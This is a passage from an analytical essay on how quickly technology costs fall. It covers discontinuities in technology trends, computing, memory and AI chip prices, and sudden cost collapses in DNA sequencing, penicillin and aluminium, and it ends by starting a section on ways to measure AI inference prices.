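The measure is intuitive, but the result depends on how frequent the data points are. If the invented drug has no price for the year in the middle of its drop, the drop counts as one discontinuity of 43 years. If every year has a price, it counts as two, of about 21 and 10 years, because the first raises the past rate used to measure the second. A slow trend also needs a much smaller drop to produce a discontinuity than a fast one does. A product that gets 1% cheaper each year needs a one-year fall of only about 10%, while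 the chip would have to become about 275 times cheaper in a year.

To deal with noise, a researcher judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend, and AI Impacts called the clear departures "robust". This serves the same purpose as K in the break test, but relies on judgement instead of calculation.

| | All discontinuities | Robust only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
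| 100 years or more | 39 | 14 |

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, and 12 of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The 14 in the table came from only ten events, because one event can break several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
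- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

None of the ten was a jump in cost. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper. The price of books in England fell steeply after the invention of printing, but the earlier trend is too unclear to say whether this was a discontinuity. Most discontinuities were in what AI Impacts called product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the whole purpose of the product. The 16 feature trends had 73 discontinuities, while six trends in overall product performance had two. Cost per unit of service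 is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, which suggests that discontinuities in cost curves are rarer than the totals imply, though six trends are thin evidence for this.

The first flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the ocean until 1919, so until then their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. The first to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. A cost curve can drop suddenly in the same way when its unit requires a minimum quality and a cheap, rapidly improving product first reaches that minimum.

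The main weakness of AI Impacts' study is that its researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They collected about 90 suggestions from colleagues, readers and the public, and pursued those with usable data. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the aim was to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and when they arise, without estimating how common they are among technologies in general. The 12 of 38 trends found to have a large, robust jump therefore give only a loose upper bound on the share among all technologies. A LessWrong forum post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, examined 50 technologies meant to be a roughly random selection and put the share with a big discontinuity at between 8% and 24%.

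The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential progress, which put the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that fits this growth, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Missing records can create jumps as well. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend, perhaps only because nobody has found data on earlier machines.

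Finally, whether a technology counts as an outlier depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a related objection that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in a debate about how suddenly AI will advance. He argued that progress can look gradual in hindsight to people who know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

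## Computing and data storage: fast declines that lasted decades

Transistors, memory chips and hard disks all pass the speed test, but their Santa Fe records cover a few decades at most. The cost of computation has a much longer history, and it barely fell for almost a century of that time.

### The cost of a computation since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. It measures the cost of a standard computation, defined so that a person working by hand does one per second. At that rate, a person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost includes the machine, spread over its working life, and the expense of running it.

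A million computations by hand took 278 hours and cost about $460 in 2006 dollars. By 2006 a personal computer did them for about $0.00000000006, roughly seven trillion times less. The cost fell at a log rate of 0.19 over the whole period, but almost all of the fall came after the Second World War.

| Period | Log rate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 36% |
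| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 46% |

A statistical test puts the most likely date of the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Before then, calculating machines relied on moving parts, and the best were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 1946 the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan lost four of five contests to an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. Electronic machines were not limited by the speed of moving parts. The typical device went from less than one cycle a second in 1900–1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s. The fast decline began with vacuum tubes, about two decades before Moore described his trend in chips.

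Estimates of the same early machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three, but this hardly matters when the total decline is a factor of seven trillion. A more serious concern is that Nordhaus had to chain together several measures of speed, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. To check the chained index, he had a personal computer do about a trillion simple sums. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct measure and 410 billion times as fast by the index.

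The cost of computation kept falling rapidly after 2006, and the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, according to Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). The paper accounts for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet.

### Why shrinking components made computing cheaper

Since the 1960s, most of the fall in cost has come from making chip components smaller. Manufacturers print these components on a silicon wafer, and each new generation of equipment prints finer features. The industry counts a generation as a 30% cut in the width of the smallest feature. Cutting both length and width by 30% leaves 49% of the area (0.7 × 0.7), so about twice as many components fit on the same piece of silicon (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel 2017, *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*).

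The same step makes each transistor switch about 1.4 times as fast, because the distances inside it are shorter. If engineers also lower the voltage in proportion, each transistor uses about half as much power, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off no more heat than its predecessor. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Twice as many transistors working 1.4 times as fast do about 2.9 times as much work.

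If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a computation falls by the same factor in every chip generation. Intel took an average of 2.9 years per generation from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014, which implies log rates of 0.37 and 0.56. The decade rates since 1965 in the table above scatter around these two values.

A plant that can print finer features can use them in processors, memory or phone chips, so buyers of all these products help pay for each new process. For example, Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed them to draw images for computer games, and they later became the standard hardware for AI.

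For prices to keep falling, buyers also have to spend more in total, because each generation of chip plant costs more than the last. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, quote an estimate that the cost of a plant doubles every three years. DRAM revenue grew nearly as fast. Cumulative production doubled in a little over a year, a log rate of about 0.65, while the price fell at 0.45, so revenue grew at about 0.2 a year and doubled every three and a half years. If demand for memory had responded much less to price, makers would have struggled to pay for the next plant, and prices would probably have fallen more slowly.

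The gains from lower voltage were the first to end. By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer raise the number of cycles a chip completes each second without overheating it. Intel responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them. The performance of new desktop chips on standard tests rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. In 2015 Intel's chief executive acknowledged that a generation now took about two and a half years.

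### Memory chips and hard disks

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* puts the fall in the price of memory at tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, a log rate of 0.46. Over 63 years, that compounds to a fall of about four trillion times. The early part of the series must cover older kinds of memory, since DRAM went on sale only around 1970. From 2010, the decline slowed to tenfold in about 14 years, a log rate of 0.16. Each DRAM cell stores data as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which is harder to shrink than a transistor.

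Memory prices have since risen. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that they had returned to about their 2007 level, and cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that they had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, largely because of demand from AI companies. A fivefold rise in two and a half years is the clearest recent break in the price of memory, with a break statistic of about −3 against the slow trend since 2010 and −4.5 against the long-run trend.

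This rise can also be used to test how much the long-run rate depends on the last price in the series. Suppose memory became ten times cheaper every five years from 1957 to 2007 and cost the same in 2026 as in 2007. The average log rate over the 69 years would be 0.33, and subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.24, just under the speed test's cut-off of 0.25. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would raise the average rate slightly.

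Hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters, became cheaper at a log rate of 0.58 in the Santa Fe records. AIwire (2014) cited a very similar estimate by the software engineer Matthew Komorowski, that the storage a dollar buys had doubled every 14 months. Disks by then cost less than 10 cents a gigabyte, and Komorowski expected them to reach 1 cent soon. At his rate, the fall from 10 cents to 1 cent would take about four years.

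TechTarget's *SSD prices drop 7% while SAS HDD costs surge 18%* (2025) reports that the price of SAS disks rose from 4.1 to 4.9 cents a gigabyte over two quarters. Companies use these disks in servers, and they cost more than ordinary consumer drives. Disk makers had increased capacity mainly by packing magnetic bits more closely, but bits that are too small lose their data to heat.

*Historical Notes*, a record of drive prices that grew out of a 1996 email exchange, lists a Quantum drive from that year at 17 cents a megabyte, or about $170 a gigabyte. The SAS price in 2025 is lower by a factor of about 3,500, after 29 years. That is a log rate of 0.28 a year before adjusting for inflation, half the rate in the Santa Fe records. The comparison is approximate because the two drives are of different types.

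### Whether progress itself sped up

The cost of computation fell faster after 1985 than before, whereas an exponential decline has a constant percentage rate. Nagy and colleagues tested whether such acceleration was general, using six measures of information technology: storage capacity, transmission speed and calculating speed, each with and without its cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century, and the team kept only the data points that set a new record.

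They fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y(t) is the performance at time t, and α and β set the starting level and the pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shortens by 0.69 × |λ| years each year. The estimated λ was statistically significantly below zero for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential.

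A doubling time that keeps shortening by a fixed amount must eventually reach zero, at which point the formula gives infinite performance. The curve must therefore fail at some point, but the data were too limited for a useful estimate of when. Other curves fitted about as well. Two exponentials joined at a break, the pattern Nordhaus found for computing, scored better on five of the six measures after a penalty for the extra parameters, but the margins were too small to choose between the two curves.

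Later data fit a break in the trend better than continued acceleration. The cost of computation fell more slowly in 1995–2006 than in 1985–1995, and more slowly again from the mid-2010s. Declines in memory and disk costs also slowed. Extrapolating the accelerating curve in 2011 would have predicted faster declines.

### How statisticians lost track of microprocessor prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index showed microprocessor prices falling by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, the same rate as the median technology in the Santa Fe records. Byrne and colleagues argued that the index was flawed and that prices were still falling by about 42% a year.

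The official index was a matched-model index, which follows the price of each unchanged product over time. This works well when makers cut the prices of old chips as better ones arrive, as Intel did with every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001. But Intel cut list prices within a year for only about 60% of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012.

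Suppose a chip that scores 100 on a performance test costs $200, and a year later Intel introduces one that scores 150 for $200 without changing the old chip's price. Each point of performance costs a third less on the new chip, but the matched-model index shows no change because neither chip's price moved.

A hedonic index handles this case by using regression to separate price from quality. Byrne and colleagues took pairs of adjacent years and estimated

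ln P = a + b × ln(performance) + d × D

where P is the price of a chip, and D is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first. The coefficient d is then the change in log price between the two years for a chip of given performance. They measured performance by timing chips on a standard set of tasks, such as word processing and speech recognition.

| Average yearly fall in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
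|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic index using measured performance | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic index using technical features | 41% | 18% | 14% |

A hedonic index can fail too. The one in the last row used features such as clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 while performance kept improving, so the index missed much of the gain in quality.

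Nobody outside Intel knows whether customers paid the flat list prices for older chips. If large buyers received discounts, the recorded prices were wrong. If they did not, older chips became poor value and few people would have bought them. Because the prices of older chips are misleading in both cases, Byrne and colleagues preferred an index that uses only each chip's first four quarters on sale.

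The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) announced a switch to hedonic estimates for desktop processors, using a regression that must include a performance test. The first quarterly estimate was a 0.7% rise with a standard error of about six percentage points, so estimates for individual quarters are very noisy. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) reports that microprocessor prices still change mainly when new products replace old ones.

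Part of the slowdown in official computer prices may have the same cause. Government data analysed by the Federal Reserve (2015) showed that the yearly fall in prices for computers and related equipment shrank from 10.6% to 2.3% over about a decade. But the price of a whole computer is a different measure from the price of computation. In 2005 a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a processor worth $218, and Nordhaus thought it unlikely that the other parts had become cheaper as quickly.

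Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's profit margins on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, so cheaper production explains only part of the steep fall in prices in the 1990s.

### The price of AI chips

The price of computing power from AI chips has fallen quickly in recent years, but not exceptionally so by the standards of computing. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this measure of performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The price of a unit of computing power therefore fell by about a third each year, a log rate of 0.40.

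Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A comparison over nine years gives the same average log rate of 0.40. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but has 200 times the computing power, so it provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar.

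*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 41% a year (a log rate of 0.34) for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a low precision that suits AI, and 31% a year for 32-bit numbers. Part of the 16-bit gain came from changes that Nvidia can make only once, such as adding circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and for multiplying whole matrices in 2017.

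Both studies use the maximum speed in the makers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach. Chips also spend time moving data to and from memory, which improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and access speed 8%. An AI system limited by memory gains far less than 41% a year from better chips. Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out.

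### Results of the three tests

The table shows the results of the speed, break and learning tests for each series. Where no direct estimate of the noise K was available, K comes from Farmer and Lafond's fitted line relating noise to speed.

| Series | Log rate | Speed | Break | Learning rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, 1850–2006 | 0.19 | no | yes, about 1944 | no production data |
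| Computation, 1945–2006 | 0.47 | yes | marginal, about 1985 | no production data |
| Transistors | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| Memory, 1957–2020 | 0.46 | yes | no | no (38%) |
| Hard disks (Santa Fe record) | 0.58 | yes | no | no |
| Microprocessors, 2000–2013, hedonic | 0.58 | yes | no | no production data |
| Microprocessors, 2000–2013, official index | 0.33 | no | no | no production data |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 0.34 | narrowly no | no | not calculated |
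| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 0.40 | too short to tell | no | no (19%) |

The break in computation around 1944 does not depend on the choice of K. On Farmer and Lafond's line, the break statistic for the following decade is about 50. Even with ten times as much noise, to allow for the poor early data, it is about 5, still above the cut-off of 3. The statistic for the acceleration after 1985 is 3.6, only just above the cut-off.

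Microprocessors pass the speed test with the hedonic price index but not with the official one. Their rate minus two standard errors is 0.32 with the hedonic index and 0.18 with the official index. GPUs come close to passing, at 0.21.

No series with production data passes the learning test, because production growth was as unusual as the price declines. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar also bought about 2.5 times as much computing power by the end, so the computing power sold grew roughly 40-fold, a log rate of 1.34 per year. If earlier sales had grown at the same pace, the learning rate would be about 19%, slightly below that of solar modules.

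## DNA sequencing, penicillin and aluminium: sudden collapses

Between October 2007 and October 2011, the estimated cost of reading a human genome fell about 920-fold. At its average rate of decline since 1945, the cost of computing takes nearly 15 years to fall that much. Costs also collapsed for penicillin in the 1940s and aluminium after 1886. In all three collapses, a new production process replaced an old one.

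### What the sequencing figures measure

Sequencing DNA means finding the order of the four chemical bases along it. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has collected cost figures since 2001 from the sequencing centres it funds. The figures include labour, chemicals, utilities, overheads, initial data processing and the machines, whose price is spread over three years. They exclude quality checks, the development of new technology, the management of individual projects and all later analysis, including assembling and interpreting the genome.

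NHGRI estimates the cost of a genome by multiplying the average cost of a megabase (a million bases) at its centres by 3,000, and then by the coverage, the number of times a machine must read each base for a reliable result. Coverage was 6 for the older machines and 30 for most newer ones, which read shorter pieces. A megabase cost $397 in October 2007, so a genome cost 397 × 3,000 × 6, or about $7.1 million. By April 2008 a megabase cost $15, so a genome cost 15 × 3,000 × 30, or about $1.35 million. In those six months the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold, while the cost of a base fell 26-fold.

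Real projects could cost more than the NHGRI estimate. Sequencing the dog genome, which is similar in size to the human one, cost about $30 million, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The NHGRI estimate for October 2005, the year the dog genome was published, was $13.8 million. The often-quoted $2.7 billion for the first human genome is not comparable with either figure, because it also covered mapping, early technology and the genomes of other species.

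| Date | Estimated cost of a human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million |
| October 2007 | $7.15 million |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 |
| January 2015 | $3,970 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

The last figure comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list $562 for that month, but after 2015 their cost-per-genome column lags their cost-per-megabase column by three reports, so the $562 almost certainly belongs to August 2021.

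| Period | Total fall | Log rate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 13-fold | 0.43 | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | 920-fold | 1.71 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | 15-fold | 0.25 | 22% |
| Whole record | 181,000-fold | 0.59 | 44% |

These rates are in nominal dollars, and adjusting for inflation would add about 0.02 to the log rate for the whole record. The four fastest consecutive years cover a fifth of the record but account for 56% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The cost fell 21-fold in the first of those years. The Santa Fe series has a higher log rate, 0.84 rather than 0.59, because it ends before most of the slow years.

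The break statistic for the four fast years is about 6, twice the cut-off, even though sequencing was already getting cheaper at a rate typical of computing. AI Impacts' measure would not detect the break, because the largest drop between two reports put sequencing less than two years ahead of its earlier trend, and AI Impacts requires ten.

### How the new machines replaced the old

Until 2007 the centres used a method that Frederick Sanger introduced in the 1970s. A machine copies one fragment of DNA many times, using some altered bases that carry a coloured dye and stop the copying, so the copies end at different points. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube called a capillary, and the order of the colours gives the order of the bases. Each capillary reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time, so reading ten times as many bases takes ten times as many capillary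 runs.

Massively parallel sequencing reads a huge number of DNA fragments at once. In the version that came to dominate, technicians chop the DNA into short pieces and fix them to a glass surface, where enzymes copy each piece into a small cluster. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface, and each cluster adds one base and glows in that base's colour. A camera photographs the surface, and the machine removes the dye. This cycle repeats 75 to 150 times, reading one base from every cluster each time. Because each wash and photograph covers all the clusters, packing twice as many onto the surface nearly halves the cost per base.

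The company 454 Life Sciences launched the first such machine in 2005. According to *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies*, the new machines also automated steps that had needed several people. NHGRI left them out of its cost curve until January 2008, by which time the centres had moved them into routine production. If the figures had included the new machines from the start, the fall would probably have begun earlier and been less steep.

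The new method also depended on the old one. A read of 100 bases is too short to place without a guide, and the first human genome, which scientists had assembled at great expense from longer reads, provided one. The later figures are therefore for re-reading a genome whose general layout is known. Assembling an unfamiliar genome requires more coverage and costs more.

### Why sequencing costs levelled off

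The gain from replacing Sanger's method could happen only once. After 2011 the centres were improving a process they already had, and the cost rose by 43% between January and October 2014. The largest fall after 2011, from $4,211 to $1,363 between April and July 2015, came from a new machine. Without that fall, the log rate since 2011 would have been about 0.15.

Illumina promised a human genome for less than $1,000 with its HiSeq X Ten, but sold the machines only in sets of ten, for $10 million, and only for human DNA, as Hall (2014) complained in *It's only human*. *Illuminating the future of DNA sequencing* (Watson, 2014) attributes the human-only restriction to licensing, because Illumina's own test data showed that the machine could read other DNA.

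A supplier with strong rivals could hardly have imposed such terms. The FTC, the US competition regulator, later called Illumina a monopolist with more than 90% of the American market for this kind of equipment. The NHGRI curve includes Illumina's profit margins, because it counts what the centres pay the company for machines and chemicals. The events of 2022 suggest that weak competition slowed the decline. Several rivals brought out new machines, and within months Illumina announced one that would cut the cost of a genome from about $560 to $200. But weak competition cannot be the whole explanation, because the curve began to flatten in about 2012, when the centres were still reporting results from competing machines.

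Prices have fallen further since the NHGRI series ended. Ultima Genomics (2025), a new rival to Illumina that uses silicon wafers instead of the usual glass, cut its price to $0.24 per million reads and advertised an $80 genome. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. The fall from $80 to $60 in 20 months works out to about 16% a year, so newer machines have restarted the decline, but at a slower pace than in 2008. Prices from different companies are also only loosely comparable. Illumina (2025) objected that Ultima excludes 4.2% of the genome when it measures accuracy, though Illumina has a commercial interest in the point.

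Joining these prices to the NHGRI series would be wrong. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* (2025) explains that advertised prices assume a machine running at full capacity and usually exclude sample preparation, data storage and interpretation. It puts the full cost of a patient's genome test at about $3,400. If sequencing accounts for $200 of that, making it free would lower the total by only 6%, so a hospital's costs no longer follow the sequencing curve, even when that curve is steep.

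### Penicillin in the 1940s

Penicillin comes from a mould, which the first producers grew in small flasks as a layer on the surface of a nutrient broth. Pure penicillin made up only 0.002 to 0.006 per cent of the broth, according to Time's wartime report *Penicillin Production*. To make more, producers had to prepare more flasks, keep each one free of other microbes and empty it by hand.

Scientists at a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, bred higher-yielding strains of the penicillin mould and found that it grew much faster on a mixture of milk sugar and corn steep liquor, a by-product of processing maize. After a worldwide search, the best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market (USDA Agricultural Research Service, *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*). The laboratory also helped to develop deep-tank fermentation, in which the mould grows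 throughout a large stirred tank supplied with sterile air, not just on the surface, so output depends on the tank's volume.

Time reported that the tank method shortened the mould's minimum growing cycle from six days to three, saved much labour and helped to cut the price of penicillin by nearly 85%. NDHI's *Medical Innovation* compares one-litre flasks, which yielded less than 1%, with 10,000-gallon tanks, which yielded 80% to 90%.

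| Date | Price of 100,000 units | Fall since July 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1943 | $20 | |
| Later in the war | about $3.40 | 6-fold |
| 1946 | $0.55 | 36-fold |
| 1949 | less than $0.10 | more than 200-fold |
| Later, in bulk | less than $0.02 | more than 1,000-fold |

(Two of these prices come from the Department of Agriculture, which quotes them per dose. Its price for 1943 matches NDHI's price for 100,000 units, so a dose was probably about that size.)

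From 1943 to 1949, the price of penicillin fell at a log rate of at least 0.88 a year (about 59%), and slightly faster after adjusting for inflation. This is fast enough to pass the speed test. Nobody can run the break test, because there was hardly any penicillin to buy in 1940 and it had no market price before the collapse.

The collapse in price also required guaranteed customers and cooperation between competitors. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*, British researchers could not arrange large-scale manufacture at home, so they turned to the United States in 1942, and more than twenty American companies joined the government's programme. The government passed strains and methods from one group to another. In spring 1943 the US Army agreed to buy 150 million units a week, and by 1944 it was taking 85% of American output, according to HistoryNet. At $20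 per 100,000 units, the weekly order would have cost $30,000, very little for an army at war but a great deal for hospitals.

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, 6,800 billion in 1945 and 133,229 billion in 1949. If it grew steadily between 1945 and 1949, cumulative production doubled between 13 and 14 times after 1943, and the 200-fold fall in price corresponds to a learning rate of about 32%. That is below the rate for memory chips. Penicillin became cheap so quickly because those doublings took six years rather than the decades a typical industry needs.

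The price kept falling after the war. Time magazine later reported that competition had halved the bulk price within months, to less than 2 cents per 100,000 units. During the war, the million units needed to treat a severe case of blood poisoning had cost $35. At the new bulk price, they cost less than 20 cents. Process improvements could not continue at the same pace, since a process that already yields 80% can gain at most a quarter more from better recovery. Further price cuts also mattered less and less to patients, because the doctor, the syringe and the pharmacy now accounted for most of the cost of treatment.

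### Aluminium after 1886

Aluminium is the most common metal in the earth's crust, but before 1886 it cost about as much as silver, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*. It was hard to separate from oxygen. Aluminium oxide's melting point is too high for a furnace to smelt it by heat alone, and passing an electric current through an aluminium salt dissolved in water produces aluminium hydroxide instead of metal.

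In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium from its oxide. They dissolved the oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral that contains no water and melts at about half the oxide's melting temperature, and passed a strong current through the mixture. Aluminium collects at the bottom of the cell, and the oxygen combines with the carbon rods that bring in the current.

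According to the Electrochemical Society, the first two cells at Hall's Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later Alcoa, ran at 1,750 amperes with 16 volts across the pair and made 50 pounds of metal a day. That is 28 kilowatts, or about 13 kilowatt-hours per pound of aluminium. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost 13 cents a pound, a negligible part of an $8 price but two fifths of the price in 1900. Cheap power therefore became important only after the new process had removed most of the other costs. The company opened its first plant at Niagara Falls in 1895 to use hydroelectric power.

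| Date | Price per pound |
|---|---|
| 1850s | about $17 |
| Before the early 1880s | $12 |
| After improvements in the early 1880s | $4 |
| Hall's pilot plant, 50 pounds a day | $8 |
| Hall's pilot plant, 450 pounds a day | $2 |
| 1893 | $0.78 |
| 1900 | $0.33 |
| 1940 | $0.19 |

The prices come from different markets and do not form a consistent series. The Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* describes a fall from $12 to $4 before Hall's process existed, while the materials society ASM International puts the pilot plant's starting price at $8. Either the price had risen again by 1888 or the two figures refer to different grades or quantities. If $4 is right, the price fell about as fast just before the invention as after it. Physics Today's *Hall-Héroult process* describes a 100-fold fall in production cost, but the recorded prices fell only about 50-fold between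 the 1850s and 1900.

Aluminium's price fell about 24-fold in 12 years from $8, a log rate of 0.27 a year, which is too slow to pass the speed test after allowing for noise. The break is also hard to measure because there are so few earlier prices, so aluminium is the weakest of the three cases. Its price did fall very fast in the first two years, dropping to a quarter when the pilot plant added two dynamos and raised its output ninefold.

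Aluminium's price decline then slowed. The price fell 12% a year from 1893 to 1900, stayed at about 33 cents for the next three years, and fell by less than 3% a year after inflation from 1900 to 1940. The energy needed to make aluminium limited further declines. The theoretical minimum for making a pound this way is about 3 kilowatt-hours, and modern smelters use 6 or 7, about half as much as Hall's first cells. Market power may also have kept the price up. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, dates the last major patent dispute to 1903, by which time Hall's company led the world industry.

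### Room to fall and buyers to pay for it

The old processes had costs that the product itself did not require. A Sanger machine used a separate capillary run for each fragment, penicillin flasks had to be handled separately, and the old way of making aluminium consumed sodium, itself an expensive metal. The new processes eliminated these costs. For aluminium, the minimum electricity cost was 3 cents (3 kilowatt-hours at one cent each), compared with a price of $8. Ore and carbon rods add to that minimum, but the total was still far below the price. Sequencing and penicillin have no minimum that is as simple to calculate.

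Large falls in unit cost need buyers for the extra output, or else the big new plants stand idle.

| Case | Fall in price | Rise in yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing at NHGRI centres, 2007–2011 (per base) | 4,600-fold | 2,600-fold |
| Penicillin in the United States, 1943–1949 | more than 200-fold | 6,300-fold |
| Aluminium at Hall's company, 1888–1900 | 24-fold | 270-fold |

Buyers of penicillin and aluminium spent far more in total as prices fell. At the pilot plant, a day's output was worth $400 at the old price and $900 at the new one. But this demand had to be developed. Before 1887, aluminium was used mainly for jewellery, instruments and clocks, and the company had to build a plant to roll and draw the metal into sheet and wire, according to ASM International.

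Sequencing differed because the NHGRI centres had a nearly fixed budget, about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011, and spent the savings on reading more DNA. This makes Wright's law misleading here. When spending is constant, output doubles each time the price halves, so the apparent learning rate is close to 50% whatever caused the price to fall. The calculated rate for these four years, 58% per base, is therefore not evidence that experience made sequencing cheaper.

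### New processes that stalled

Famous cost collapses are a biased sample, because people remember the new processes that won. The sequencing records also include some that lost. The 454, the first massively parallel sequencing machine, began the change in 2005 but appears in the NHGRI cost curve for only one quarter. At the start of 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures on it and on another early rival, SOLiD, because Illumina's machines had taken over. A forecaster who bet on the 454 in 2005 would have correctly predicted the collapse in sequencing costs but picked a machine that lost.

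During the war the American and British governments also paid chemists to develop a synthetic route to penicillin, which many expected to replace fermentation, but no usable factory process resulted. By the time the chemist John Sheehan published a complete synthesis of one form of penicillin in 1957, fermentation was so cheap that synthesis had little chance of competing.

The closest comparison to sequencing is DNA synthesis, which writes DNA instead of reading it. Laboratories often buy both, and prices for both fell quickly for years. The decline in synthesis prices then slowed. Rob Carlson, who plots the two curves together, considers the reasons entirely different from those in sequencing. Synthesis had no equivalent of the 2008 change. For decades its suppliers kept using a chemistry from the early 1980s that builds a strand one base at a time. Small errors at each step limit the strand's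 length. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, only 37% of strands reach 100 bases intact, and 13% reach 200. Making many strands in parallel lowers the cost of short pieces but does not raise this limit, so long pieces still have to be assembled and checked.

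## What the price of AI inference measures

The price of AI inference can be measured in several ways, and the trend depends on the measure. The list price of an unchanged model has barely fallen since 2025. The cost of reaching a given test score has fallen many times over, while the cost of running the best available model has risen. The 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye reported applies only to the cost of reaching a given score.

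### Five prices

Analysts use the word "price" for at least five quantities:

- The price of an unchanged model is what a provider charges per token for the same model from month to month. A matched-model index follows this price.
- The price of tokens at constant quality is what a token costs from a model of a given capability, whichever models happen to be on sale. A hedonic index estimates it.
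- The cost at a fixed score follows the cheapest model that reaches that score.
- The price of a completed task is what a buyer pays for a piece of work, using the models that the buyer really uses.
- The price of the best available model is what it costs to run the most capable model of the day on a given set of questions.

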